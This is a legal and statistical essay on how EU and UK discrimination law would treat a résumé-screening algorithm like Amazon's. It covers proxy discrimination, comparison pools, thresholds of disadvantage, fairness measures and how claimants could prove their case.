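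Whether a court calls discrimination direct or indirect depends partly on which groups it compares, as Weerts and colleagues noted in their 2023 analysis of Amazon's tool. Take a workplace dress code. If the court compares religious with non-religious employees, the code leaves many religious people unaffected, which suggests that any discrimination is indirect. If it compares employees whose religion requires particular clothing with everyone else, the code disadvantages one well-defined group. Amazon's tool raises the same problem. It may never have marked down most women's résumés for the word "women's", but the résumés it did mark down for that word came mostly, and perhaps entirely, from women.

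### How close is close enough?

Weerts and colleagues explain that for UK courts to find direct discrimination, a criterion must correspond exactly with the protected characteristic. This means that everyone it disadvantages must have the characteristic, though it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James*, the pension rule disadvantaged only men, and only those aged 60 to 64. Even this depends on how the group is defined, since women under 60 also had to pay.

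The EU court has been more flexible. In *WABE*, it was prepared to treat a ban on conspicuous signs as direct religious discrimination, even though the ban would also affect somebody who wore a large badge for political reasons. The Court has never said how much overlap it requires between the people a rule affects and the protected group. Kelly-Lyth notes that it could be nearly 100%, or perhaps 90% or 80%.

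Weerts and colleagues suggest that no percentage would capture what the courts look for. A statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination, but in the direct cases the claimant could say that the criterion applied to them because of a protected characteristic. Mr James would have reached pension age if he had been a woman, and a Muslim woman can say that she would not wear a headscarf if not for her religion. Weerts and colleagues call this a deterministic relationship and acknowledge that no court has explicitly described it.

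Not every "but for" connection counts, either. In one UK case, *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. She lost because the reason for the dismissal was the end of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

To apply these cases to software, Weerts and colleagues divide the inquiry into two parts. Proxy capacity is how far one can infer a protected characteristic from another feature. For direct discrimination, the link must be inextricable. Proxy use is how much the model relies on that feature, to the person's disadvantage, when it produces a score. Proxy capacity often exists without proxy use. For example, a photograph usually reveals skin colour, but not every program that analyses faces uses skin colour to someone's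 disadvantage.

They illustrate capacity with the Adult dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Their measure is mutual information, or how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. For sex (S) and a person's relationship to the householder (R), the usual formula is:

I(S; R) = Σ p(s, r) × ln[p(s, r) / (p(s) × p(r))]

Here p(s, r) is the share of people with a particular combination, such as female and "Wife", and the sum runs over all combinations. The result is zero if the features are unrelated. Relationship was the best proxy for sex, at 0.271, followed by marital status at 0.112. Education scored 0.005.

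Weerts and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their figure matches a calculation with natural logarithms, for which the maximum in this dataset is about 0.64. Relationship therefore removes some 43% of the uncertainty about a person's sex. That is more than 0.271 suggests, but hardly an inextricable link. The separate categories give a different picture:

| Relationship to householder | Female | Male |
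|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

"Husband" and "Wife" reveal a person's sex almost perfectly, but the overall figure is much lower because more than half of the people fall into other categories. Similarly, everyone who used the word "women's" in the example of the 1,000 résumés was a woman, but the word's mutual information with sex is only about 0.07 out of a possible 0.33, because most women did not use it. An employer that checked only such averages would probably miss the feature most likely to cause it legal trouble.

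A perfect association may not be enough either. All 23 people in the dataset whose native country was Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find an inextricable link, partly because the group is so small and partly because of *Jyske Finans*. "Husband" is different because the word means a man.

Proxy use is fairly easy to test for a single word. In a weighted list, one can read the word's weight. With access to a more complicated model, one can delete the word from a résumé and rescore it. Weerts and colleagues expect this to identify résumés marked down for the word "women's". To count as proxy use, the word must significantly influence the result, though it need not be the main cause. A penalty of a hundredth of a star would probably not qualify.

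The framework covers only the clearest cases. Weerts and colleagues warn that a model may pass both parts of the test and still discriminate directly in some other way.

### Colleges, clubs and verbs

Of the features Dastin reported, attendance at an all-women's college is the strongest candidate for direct discrimination. If only women could study there, a penalty for attending meets even the UK test, and it doesn't matter that most women studied elsewhere. Kelly-Lyth compares this to a paper form on which an employer takes five points off anyone who attended a girls' school. The employer would be liable whatever the person filling in the form was thinking. Weerts and colleagues likewise question whether attendance at an all-women's college could be an "apparently neutral criterion".

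Some colleges have changed their admission rules, which can make it harder to infer a person's sex from attendance. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls. Attendance alone may then be a weak indicator of sex, but attendance and age together could identify a group made up only of men. They call this combination a complex proxy, and it is unclear how complex a proxy the courts would accept.

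An employer might also argue that a man from a similar college would have lost as many points, perhaps because the college taught little computing. Kelly-Lyth's main example assumes that the name of a girls' school produces a lower score than the name of a boys' school, and Dastin did not report how Amazon's tool treated men's colleges. The argument would probably fail if the model penalised the college's name, because no man could have earned a degree there and because the employer's practical reasons did not help it in *Dekker*. The argument would be stronger if the model penalised a lack of computing courses wherever the applicant had studied.

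The word "women's" is harder to classify. A man may have coached a women's team or built a website that sells women's clothes, and a model that only counts words would penalize him too. If 30 women and one man used the word, women would make up 97% of the people disadvantaged, just short of exact correspondence. Given *WABE*, an EU court might still call this direct discrimination. A woman who captained the women's chess club can say that she would not have been in it but for her sex, while a man who coached a women's team can't say the same about his role.

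In the UK, a claimant may have an answer to the problem of the coach, because the protected characteristic behind the worse treatment can be someone else's. Krupiy explains in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010* (2024) that courts treat this as direct discrimination by association. If the coach lost points because he worked with women, he may be a victim of sex discrimination too. His lost points would then be poor evidence that the penalty had nothing to do with sex.

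The employer could cite *Lee v Ashers* (2018) in reply. In that case, a bakery had refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The UK Supreme Court held that this was not discrimination based on sexual orientation, partly because people of any orientation may support gay marriage. Krupiy reports that the Court required an "indissociable" link, not just a loose connection to the characteristic, and thought it "unwise" to define how close the link must be. An employer could argue that men are also interested in women's sport or women's health. But the bakers objected to a message, whereas the word "women's" on a résumé often describes something the applicant did as a woman. A UK court could reasonably decide for either side.

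The verbs "executed" and "captured" are not inherently discriminatory, because both sexes use them and many of the people who missed out on the bonus must have been men. A woman could argue that society encourages women to describe their work more modestly, but that is a tendency, and disadvantages that arise from tendencies are usually treated as indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth nonetheless treats active verbs as a borderline case, because whether the discrimination is direct or indirect may depend on why the model came to reward them.

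### Copying biased recruiters

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that an algorithm can also discriminate directly by the subjective route. In Kelly-Lyth's summary, biased decisions may have left one group over-represented in the training data, so the algorithm learns to favour that group's traits. This is equivalent to implicit bias, which is direct discrimination when a person is responsible for it. If the argument is right, it applies to the verbs as well as the word "women's".

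Whether this argument covers Amazon depends on what the tool was trained to predict, which is unknown. The argument applies if the tool learned from the decisions of recruiters who undervalued women. It doesn't apply if the tool learned only to find people who resembled past applicants, since there may then have been no biased decision to copy. Two women with identical résumés and scores could therefore have different legal claims because of a design choice neither could see.

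A label based on real performance can raise the same problem. In one of Kelly-Lyth's examples, active verbs predict high sales because clients prefer to deal with men, so a model that predicts sales in effect predicts whom clients will like. The EU court held in *Bougnaoui* (2017) that customers' preferences do not excuse direct discrimination, so she thinks an employer who used the model for promotions might have no defence.

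The subjective route is hard to apply to software, which has no thoughts. Judges developed this part of the law by asking what had influenced a human being, and Weerts and colleagues left it out of their framework because the cases contain no clear test for a machine. The biased recruiters may have left the company years earlier, and the engineers may have had no prejudice. Kelly-Lyth replies that EU law does not require a culpable individual. The directives state only that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination", whereas Australian law refers to discrimination by a "person", which could be an obstacle there. Her reply deals with who is liable, but a court would still have to accept that copying a biased decision counts as making one.

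### One score, and an edited tool

Amazon's tool combined all these features in a single score. If it was a weighted list of words, a woman might lose points for "women's" and gain as many for "executed" and "captured", but a man with the same verbs would still score higher. The other terms in the score do not remove the problem, because sex need not be the only influence. Her case would be strongest if the penalty changed the outcome, for instance by keeping her out of the top five.

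Combinations of weak signals are harder to classify. Suppose that a tenth of applicants are women, and that each of five words appears on 40% of women's résumés and 10% of men's. Of the applicants who use any one of these words, 31% are women. Of those who use all five, 99% are women, provided that people choose each word independently. The combination is almost as good a proxy for sex as the word "women's", although each word looks harmless. A court might still hesitate to call this direct discrimination, because nobody could explain why being a woman leads someone to use those five words. Also, a model that penalizes each word separately doesn't use the combination as such, so it takes points off a man who uses only two of the words.

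Krupiy argues that scores built from thousands of data points don't fit well into either kind of discrimination. A low score may reflect long working hours, caring duties and several other things at once, and its effects may vary greatly among women. Her simplest example is a system that penalises people for their shoe size, which overlaps too much between the sexes to be a proxy for sex. This is a good argument about direct discrimination but a weaker one about indirect discrimination, because men's and women's heights also overlap and Kalliri still had a strong case. Krupiy also reports that Binns and colleagues proposed a further category of direct discrimination to cover harm without intent or any identifiable proxy, though they did not explain how to formulate it.

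Amazon's edits would probably have moved the tool towards indirect discrimination, because the programs no longer used "women's" or the names of the two colleges, the features most closely linked to sex. Other close proxies may have survived, such as membership of a sorority. The edits would not have helped anyone the tool had already scored. The subjective argument would also still apply, because a model trained on biased decisions can copy their bias through the word "netball" as easily as through "women's".

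This is awkward because the edits would do nothing for a woman whose résumé mentioned only netball, yet they could change her claim from one the employer had almost no way to defend to one where it could try to justify using the program.

### Would anything be left of indirect discrimination?

If courts treated every proxy for sex as sex, few cases would count as indirect discrimination. The EU court introduced the concept in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), about a company that excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme, because part-time work can be a proxy for sex. Height is also a proxy. Kalliri would very probably have been tall enough for the Greek police if she had been a man, yet the Court did not treat her case as direct discrimination. Taken literally, the "but for" test would make cases like hers direct discrimination.

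The UK test avoids this problem, since the Greek rule also excluded short men. But it makes the result depend on whether a single man is among those affected, which seems a poor reason to give the employer of a thousand women a defence. The looser EU approach doesn't depend on this, but it leaves the line between direct and indirect discrimination unclear.

Campbell and Smith (2023), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that discrimination is direct when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. This would point towards indirect discrimination in Amazon's case, as there is no sign that anyone at the company thought being a woman counted against an applicant, and the algorithm's list of weights does not regard anything as a reason. Their test is hard to reconcile with *James*, where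 the council presumably had nothing against men.

Some employers would object, with reason, that a strict rule could condemn a tool less biased than the recruiters it replaced. But implicit bias in a recruiter's decision is also direct discrimination, so an employer would have no general right to justify the old method either. Kelly-Lyth adds that the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination was already blurred before employers used algorithms, and that software only makes this easier to see, because one can often identify the reasons for its output.

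There is little case law on algorithms to settle this. Atkinson, in *Automated management, digital discrimination, and the Equality Act 2010*, written after the dispute over A-level grades in 2020, found no UK decisions on the point but thought existing law could largely cope. *Counterfactual fairness* discusses a court case about a food delivery platform that ranked its riders. The platform had deliberately protected riders from losing points after an accident at work or a technical fault, so the court could treat the program's failure to account for other reasons for absence as the company's choice. Nobody seems to have chosen the penalty on the word "women's" in that way. In her 2025 slides, Kelly-Lyth still put question marks after both "Inherently discriminatory algorithms" and "Automating subjective discrimination".

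Weerts and colleagues see a risk that the EU court would treat a tool like Amazon's as indirect discrimination, given its record on religious dress. They quote Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General (a legal adviser to the Court), who called some of the dress codes it had accepted as neutral "false neutrality". But marking down graduates of women's colleges is close enough to the pregnancy discrimination in *Dekker* that a finding of direct discrimination seems more likely than not, in the EU and the UK. A direct discrimination claim over the penalty for the word "women's" has a reasonable chance in the EU and a more doubtful one in the UK. Favouring verbs more common on men's résumés would probably count as indirect discrimination in both. A claimant would do well to plead both kinds in the alternative, so she would also need evidence about the tool's effect on women as a group.

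## How would the disadvantage to women be defined and measured?

A woman claiming indirect discrimination must first identify the practice she is challenging. Her choice largely determines whom the court compares, and it can make the same scores look like a large disadvantage to women or a trivial one.

### Naming the practice

The phrase "provision, criterion or practice" is broad, and Atkinson thinks an employer's use of automated decision-making would "undoubtedly" be a practice. But a claimant challenging a tool like Amazon's could define the practice as the weight given to one word, a whole model's score, the cut-off for the shortlist, or the policy of ranking applicants by how closely their résumés resemble past ones.

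The comparison is starkest for the weight of a single word. In the example of the 1,000 résumés, the penalty for "women's" fell on 30% of the women and none of the men. But the claimant would have to know that the penalty existed, her own résumé would have to contain the word, and the penalty would have to have affected her outcome. If recruiters read only five names, and she ranked 60th with the penalty but would have ranked 40th without it, the employer can say that it made no difference to her.

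A claimant can avoid this problem by challenging the whole score. She doesn't need to know any of the weights, because a low score kept her off the shortlist whichever words produced it. But she has to show that the model as a whole put women at a disadvantage, and bonuses for other words might partly offset the penalty for "women's".

A score harms someone only if an employer acts on it, so the cut-off matters too. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the average woman scores half a standard deviation below the average man. That puts her below about 69% of the men. The effect on the shortlist then depends on how far down the list the employer reads:

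| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's shortlisting rate ÷ men's | Women's rejection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 95% | 87% | 0.92 | 2.5 |

Every row uses the same model and scores. Choosing the top five of 100 résumés, as one of Dastin's sources described, would be close to the first row, where a woman's chance of being shortlisted is about a third of a man's. If the scores were mostly noise, as the sources also suggested, the same penalty would be small compared with the spread of scores, and all these gaps would shrink.

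The broadest policy a claimant could challenge is ranking people by their similarity to past résumés. That challenge would cover all 500 models, if they all worked that way, and would still apply after Amazon's edits, which changed some weights but not the basic method. However, a court might find the policy too abstract, particularly if some of the models gave women good scores. A claimant who challenges a single model avoids that problem but may find that it scored very few women.

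Amazon's recruiters reportedly consulted the tool's rankings without relying on them alone. A low ranking may still count as a disadvantage, even though an employer might argue that the tool decided nothing. Weerts and colleagues describe a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud that gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, which made officials more likely to examine their files by hand. The Dutch data protection authority regarded this extra scrutiny as a particular disadvantage. Its view doesn't bind an employment court, but being overlooked by recruiters seems at least as serious for someone who wants a job.

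### The comparison pool

The UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) covers two appeals, one of which depended partly on the choice of pool for comparison. Mr Naeem, an imam, worked as a prison chaplain. Chaplains' pay rose with length of service, but the Prison Service had no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002. By April 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811, according to the judgment in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017).

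An appeal tribunal had compared only chaplains employed since 2002, and on that comparison there was no disadvantage. The Supreme Court held that the pool was all the chaplains, because the pay scale applied to all of them. Lady Hale, who gave the only judgment, wrote that identifying the practice will generally identify the pool as well. She relied on an official code of practice, under which the pool contains everyone the practice affects, for better or worse, and nobody else.

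On this approach, a claimant who challenges one model's score would compare all the women with all the men whom that model scored for the job. If the employer used the model to search the web, the pool would include people who never applied and don't know they were assessed. Those searches could produce selection rates quite different from those for applicants.

Lady Hale also quoted an earlier judge's warning that the pool should not "incorporate the disputed condition". An employer therefore couldn't limit the comparison to people with at least four stars, since the stars are what the claimant is challenging. It could more reasonably leave out applicants without a licence that the law requires for the job. The Equality Act requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of the people compared, and those applicants would have failed with or without the tool.

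The pool need not consist of an employer's own applicants if, as in *Kalliri*, general facts about women and men are enough.

### Does she have to explain the gap?

The other appeal was brought by Mr Essop, an immigration officer, and colleagues at the Home Office. They were among 49 people who had failed a general skills test that they had to pass to be eligible for promotion. In 2010, a firm of occupational psychologists studied the results for the Home Office and found that the pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and that the rate for candidates aged 35 or older was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. Nobody knew the reason for either gap, but Employment Cases Update puts the likelihood of each arising by chance at 0.1%.

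The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove both why the test disadvantaged their groups and that each claimant had failed it for that reason. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. The law requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, but claimants do not have to explain how the practice causes it. Lady Hale gave the example of chess. There is no generally accepted explanation for why women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, but requiring a high grade for a job would still put women at a disadvantage.

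Atkinson points out that this lets claimants avoid the "black box" problem of algorithms whose reasoning nobody can follow. A woman who could show that a model recommended far fewer women would not have to show whether "women's", "netball" or some combination of 50 words was responsible. The employer couldn't defeat her claim by saying that its engineers didn't understand the model. *Essop* is a UK decision, but Lady Hale based it partly on the EU's definitions of indirect discrimination, none of which expressly requires a reason for the disadvantage.

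The ruling doesn't help a claimant who has no figures. Mr Essop and his colleagues could rely on a report that their employer had commissioned. The Court still sent their claims back to the employment tribunal without deciding whether the test was discriminatory.

The Home Office also worried that undeserving claimants would "coat tail" on the claims of others. For example, a candidate who failed because he didn't prepare might blame the test. Lady Hale replied that an employer may show that the practice did not cause a particular person's failure. She also defined the disadvantage as failing the test, not as being more likely to fail it. A woman who reached the shortlist despite a penalty would therefore have no claim. A woman who missed it would have a claim unless the employer could show another cause, such as that she had uploaded a blank page or that the recruiters had never opened the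 list for her job.

### How much disadvantage is enough?

The law doesn't specify how large the disadvantage must be. The Court of Justice of the EU has come closest to setting a figure in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez had each lost a job in 1991 after about 15 months. UK law allowed employees to claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years with the same employer, and fewer women than men had worked that long.

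The two women argued that, with reliable long-term statistics for the whole workforce, anything more than a minimal difference should be enough to show disadvantage. The UK government wanted a marked difference, and the European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance. The Court instead asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet it, and the Court said this did not appear, on the face of it, to be enough. But it added that a smaller gap might be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. It left the final assessment to the national court.

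The House of Lords split over the same figures in *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000), where three of the five judges held that the gap did amount to a considerable disparity by 1991. The gap had stayed between 7.8 and 8.8 percentage points from 1985 to 1990 and was still 7.1 points in 1991. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech for the majority, admitted that the figures were "in borderline country". The women still lost, because the judges thought the government had justified the rule.

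The point about persistence would help a woman challenging a tool that had been used for years. An employer that retrained its model every few months could argue that each version was new and had no record, though a claimant might answer that the policy behind them all had stayed the same.

*Seymour-Smith* also predates the present definition of indirect discrimination. A 1997 EU directive referred to a practice that disadvantages "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex, whereas the present definition requires only a "particular disadvantage". In *Essop*, Lady Hale thought it "inconceivable" that the later definitions were meant to narrow the earlier ones. Yet in *Kalliri* the EU court still looked for a rule that disadvantaged "far more women than men", though it used no percentages. Weerts and colleagues find that the Court does not use statistics consistently and often leaves its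 thresholds implicit. *Indirect Discrimination*, a commentary on *Seymour-Smith*, criticised that ruling for failing to provide clear standards.

The UK has no fixed threshold for disadvantage. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) points out that the UK has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule, although two of the three hiring products it examined used that rule to check for bias. Under the UK code of practice, whether a difference is significant depends on the context, including the size of the pool and the numbers behind the percentages.

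A different difficulty arises if women were already worse off before the employer acted. *YS v NK* (2020), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned a retired Austrian man with a large company pension. New laws made his former employer withhold part of it and cancel an annual increase. He complained of indirect sex discrimination because most people with such pensions were men.

Weerts and colleagues report that Kokott (2020), advising the Court in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 7 May 2020*, attributed any greater effect on men to the fact that men still earned more and held more management jobs. She rejected the argument that this effect was a particular disadvantage, because it was at most linked to "an already existing state of inequality". According to the International Bar Association's *Developments in Austrian and European case law on gender discrimination*,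 the Court answered that the aims of the laws could justify any indirect discrimination, if the national court agreed.

Kokott's argument would not extend to an employer who said that its tool only reflected the existing shortage of women in technical jobs. The Austrian laws took money from a group that was better off, so they did not deepen the inequality between men and women. Weerts and colleagues take her to mean that the law should apply to measures that reinforce inequality without justification, and a tool that recommends fewer women for jobs they already seldom get would do that. The employer's argument would also have defeated Mr Naeem's claim, since his lower pay reflected the Prison Service's earlier hiring, and probably most claims by part-time workers.

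### A thousand applicants

Suppose that a model scores 1,000 applicants and recommends 50 of them:

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | |
| Recommended | 46 (5.75%) | 4 (2%) | 0.35 |
| Rejected | 754 (94.25%) | 196 (98%) | 1.04 |

If the model had recommended both sexes at the same rate, about ten of the 50 would have been women. A standard test of whether chance could explain the shortfall divides the gap between the two rates by the amount such gaps typically vary when sex makes no difference:

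z = (0.0575 − 0.02) / √[0.05 × 0.95 × (1/800 + 1/200)] ≈ 2.2

The 0.05 is the overall rate of recommendation. A z of 2.2 means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Researchers commonly treat anything under 5% as statistically significant. The evidence is much weaker than in *Essop*, although the ratio of success rates is slightly worse.

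The z-score measures how strong the evidence is, but it is a poor measure of how badly the model treats women. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, z would be about 6.9, but each woman's chance of a recommendation would still be 2%. A large employer could therefore have a highly significant gap too small for a court to care about, and a small employer could have a serious gap that no statistical test would detect.

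The size of the disadvantage also depends on how one expresses it. The gap in the example is 3.75 percentage points, less than half the 8.5 points in *Seymour-Smith*. As a ratio, the disadvantage is far larger than in that case, since women in the example succeeded at 35% of the men's rate, while women in *Seymour-Smith* qualified at 89% of the men's rate. The rejection rates in the example, 98% for women and 94.25% for men, seem hardly different.

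UK guidance could lead a tribunal to compare rejection rates, the least revealing of these comparisons. Under the code of practice, as Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues quote it, tribunals should work out what proportion of each group the practice puts at a disadvantage. Read literally, that means the proportion rejected. In the House of Lords case, comparing failure rates made the disparity look larger. Women qualified at nearly the same rate as men in 1985, but 31.1% of women failed to qualify against 22.6% of men. One of the lower-court judges had suggested comparing failure rates when very few people succeed, and Lord Nicholls left the question open. In hiring, where very few succeed, comparing failure rates would hide the disparity.

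A claimant has good authority for using success rates, because Lady Hale explained the disadvantage in *Essop* by the smaller proportion of minority candidates who could pass. Success rates are also more sensible here because nearly everyone fails to get a recommendation, so the rejection rates will be close together even if the model is very unfair. If the model had recommended no women, their rejection rate would be 100% and men's would still be about 94%.

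### One shortlist proves little

A rejected woman is more likely to know about a single shortlist than about 1,000 applicants. Suppose that 80 men and 20 women apply for a job and the tool puts five people on the shortlist, all of them men. If it had picked the names at random, the probability of a list without women would be:

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

So a tool that ignored sex would produce an all-male list about one time in three. Three such lists in a row, each from a new set of applicants with the same proportions of men and women, would occur about 3% of the time (0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32). Such a run would be roughly as strong evidence as the results from the 1,000 applicants.

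With 500 models, even three all-male shortlists in a row could be due to chance. If none of the models considered sex and each produced one shortlist of this kind, about 160 of the lists would contain no women. If each produced three, about 16 models would have left women off all of them. A claimant whose vacancy used one of those 16 could honestly suspect discrimination where there was none. A court should therefore ask how she chose the lists she relies on. The combined results of all the models would be a better guide, provided that the models scored people for similar jobs.

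### If only some women lost out

Another objection is that Amazon's tool disadvantaged only women who had attended certain colleges or written "women's" on their résumés, not women in general. Most women did neither. A woman who had studied at a mixed university and listed no clubs may have scored as well as a man.

The argument that some women were not disadvantaged fails in law. Lady Hale wrote in *Essop* that a practice need not disadvantage every member of the group, and that it was "neither here nor there" that some minority candidates could pass the test. Similarly, a minimum height of 1.70 metres can disadvantage women as a group even though some women are taller. It would not help the employer at this stage to say that the model was really penalising colleges that taught little engineering. After *Naeem*, the reason for a disadvantage need not be related to the protected characteristic,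 so this is an argument about justification.

The objection has more force as a point about numbers. Let s be the share of women with the marker, and d the proportion by which the penalty cuts their chance of a recommendation. If the model treats all other women exactly as it treats men, then, leaving aside any small knock-on effects:

women's rate ÷ men's rate = 1 − s × d

If 5% of women have the marker and the penalty halves their chances, the ratio is 0.975, which no court would consider a particular disadvantage to women. If 30% have it, as in the earlier example, the ratio is 0.85. Even if the penalty excluded all of them, the ratio would be 0.70. Among the 1,000 applicants, about eight women would then be recommended instead of four, for a z of only about 1.

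The ratio of 0.35 in the worked example therefore couldn't come from the word "women's" alone unless at least 65% of the women used it. A claimant with a ratio that low would have reason to think the model was also penalising women in other ways, or that the women and men differed in their qualifications.

If the word was the only problem, the claimant would do better to challenge the weight the model gave it than the whole score. The court would then compare the 30% of women the penalty affected with the 0% of men, and that difference would not be trivial. The pool would still be everyone the model scored, because limiting it to résumés containing the word might leave no men to compare. However, she would have to prove that the penalty existed and harmed her, and a woman without the word on her résumé could not use this approach.

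### Fairness measures as evidence

Computer scientists have developed many measures of fairness, and an employer might offer one as proof that its tool is lawful. Weerts and colleagues explain that each measure assumes a view of what should be equal. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates, like those compared above. *Equalised odds* requires equal error rates, so that the model wrongly rejects suitable women as often as suitable men, and wrongly accepts unsuitable women as often as unsuitable men. *Equal calibration* requires a score to mean the same for both groups. For example, among people given a 70% chance of success, 70% of the women and 70% of the men should succeed. When the groups' underlying rates differ, a model generally cannot satisfy more than one of these measures at once.

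Error rates are only as reliable as the label used to calculate them. Suppose the company in the example of the 1,000 résumés undervalued women, and a model reproduces its decisions perfectly. Measured against the label, the model makes no errors for either sex, so it satisfies equalised odds. Yet it selects men at twice the rate of women and misses half the women who deserved to be hired. Evidence that the model was equally accurate for both sexes would then be of very little use to a court.

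Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a measure designed to fit EU law better, called conditional demographic disparity. They did not want to replace judges with a formula. As Weerts and colleagues describe their work, they argue that the law depends too much on context for anyone to automate it. Their measure starts by comparing women's share of the people rejected with their share of the people selected. For the 1,000 applicants, this is:

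196/950 − 4/50 = 20.6% − 8% = 12.6 percentage points

A positive result means that women are over-represented among those who lost out. The measure covers both those who succeeded and those who lost out, so it avoids the choice between success rates and rejection rates. The next step is to repeat the comparison among people who are alike in some respect that could legitimately explain the difference. Weerts and colleagues give the example of university courses that differ in how competitive they are. If more women apply to the competitive ones, the university may admit women at a lower rate overall while treating them equally on every course.

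The same could be true of the 1,000 applicants if they had applied for two different jobs:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 42 of 420 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 points |
| Job B | 4 of 380 (1.1%) | 2 of 180 (1.1%) | −1.2 points |
| Both | 46 of 800 (5.75%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 12.6 points |

The overall disparity arises only because most of the women applied for the job with few recommendations. A claimant who adds together the results of hundreds of models for different jobs risks finding a disparity of this kind. But the figures for each job are fragile. If one of the two women recommended for Job B had been a man, women's share of those recommendations would have fallen from 33% to 17%.

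The main weakness of the measure is that somebody has to choose the condition. Weerts and colleagues observe that the value judgements behind a measure become less explicit when users can decide which factors excuse a disparity. If an employer compared graduates of women's colleges only with one another, everybody selected or rejected in that group would be a woman, so the measured disparity would be zero however harshly the model treated them.

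If women have less experience on average, comparing only applicants with equal experience could make much of the gap disappear. In the Prison Service's case, Muslim chaplains earned less because they had shorter service, but the UK Supreme Court still compared all the chaplains. It considered length of service at the justification stage, where the employer had the burden of proof. A UK court would probably treat experience the same way. Separating applicants for different jobs is easier to defend, because they were never competing with each other.

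## How can a claimant prove a case without the data or the model?

A woman who suspects that a résumé tool marked her down usually has her résumé, the job advertisement and a rejection email. The employer or its software supplier has nearly all the other evidence. How much this weakens her case depends on which part of the claim she is trying to prove, because each part requires different evidence.

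| What has to be shown | Who must show it | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool scored her, and the score affected the outcome | Claimant | Her score and rank, the cut-off, a record of which résumés the recruiter opened | Employer |
| Women did worse as a group | Claimant | Recommendations by sex for everyone the tool scored | Employer, if anyone recorded applicants' sex |
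| She did worse because of her sex (direct discrimination) | Claimant at first, then employer | The features the model used and their weights, or her score with one word changed | Employer or supplier |
| The tool was a justified way to choose people (indirect discrimination) | Employer | The labels, tests of whether high scorers did the job well, the alternatives considered | Employer or supplier |

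To show that women did worse as a group, a claimant needs four numbers: how many women and how many men the tool scored, and how many of each it recommended. She does not need the code or the training data, because *Essop* does not require her to explain why they did worse.

Some employers don't have the four numbers either. They may ask about sex only on a separate monitoring form, or not at all, and people whose profiles a program found by crawling the web would not have filled in a form. An expert could guess each person's sex from their first name. Random mistakes in the guesses would make a gap look smaller than it is, so this method is more likely to miss discrimination than to find it where there is none.

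Without the employer's help, a claimant might count the people it hired, many of whom have public profiles. If four of the last 50 were women, and women hold 20% of such jobs nationally, hiring at random from that workforce would produce four or fewer women only about 2% of the time. But if only 12% of the employer's applicants were women, hiring at random from those applicants would produce four or fewer 27% of the time, so the count would not be evidence of discrimination. The count also doesn't separate the tool's effect from the interviewers' choices.

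The employer, not the claimant, has to prove justification. The claimant wants the labels and validation results so that she can contest the employer's claims about them. If the employer never checked whether high scorers did the job well, it has no validation results to disclose, and the lack of evidence counts against it.

Secrecy hurts claims of direct discrimination most, because the claimant must give the court some reason to think that her sex, or something inseparable from it, lowered her score. The employer could rescore her résumé without the word "women's" in a few minutes, without revealing any trade secret, and the result could settle the matter.

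Many claims would fail before reaching these questions of proof, because the applicant never learns that software was involved. Dastin's article appeared more than a year and a half after Amazon disbanded the team.

### When does the employer have to answer?

The law partly makes up for the claimant's lack of evidence by moving the burden of proof to the employer once she has a prima facie case. The EU threshold for indirect discrimination is fairly low. Weerts and colleagues describe it as a reasonable suspicion that a disadvantage affects a protected group.

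Section 136 of the UK's Equality Act has the same two stages. If there are facts from which a tribunal "could decide", without any other explanation, that the employer discriminated, it must find discrimination unless the employer shows otherwise. This rule matters most in a direct claim, where the parties dispute the reason for a low score, because in an indirect claim the employer has to prove justification anyway.

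The EU case most useful to a claimant is *Danfoss* (1989), about a Danish manufacturer that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and then added individual supplements. ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), a law report of the case, records that women earned less than men on average, a difference of nearly 7%, and that only the employer knew the criteria for the supplements. An employee therefore could not tell what had raised or lowered her pay. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

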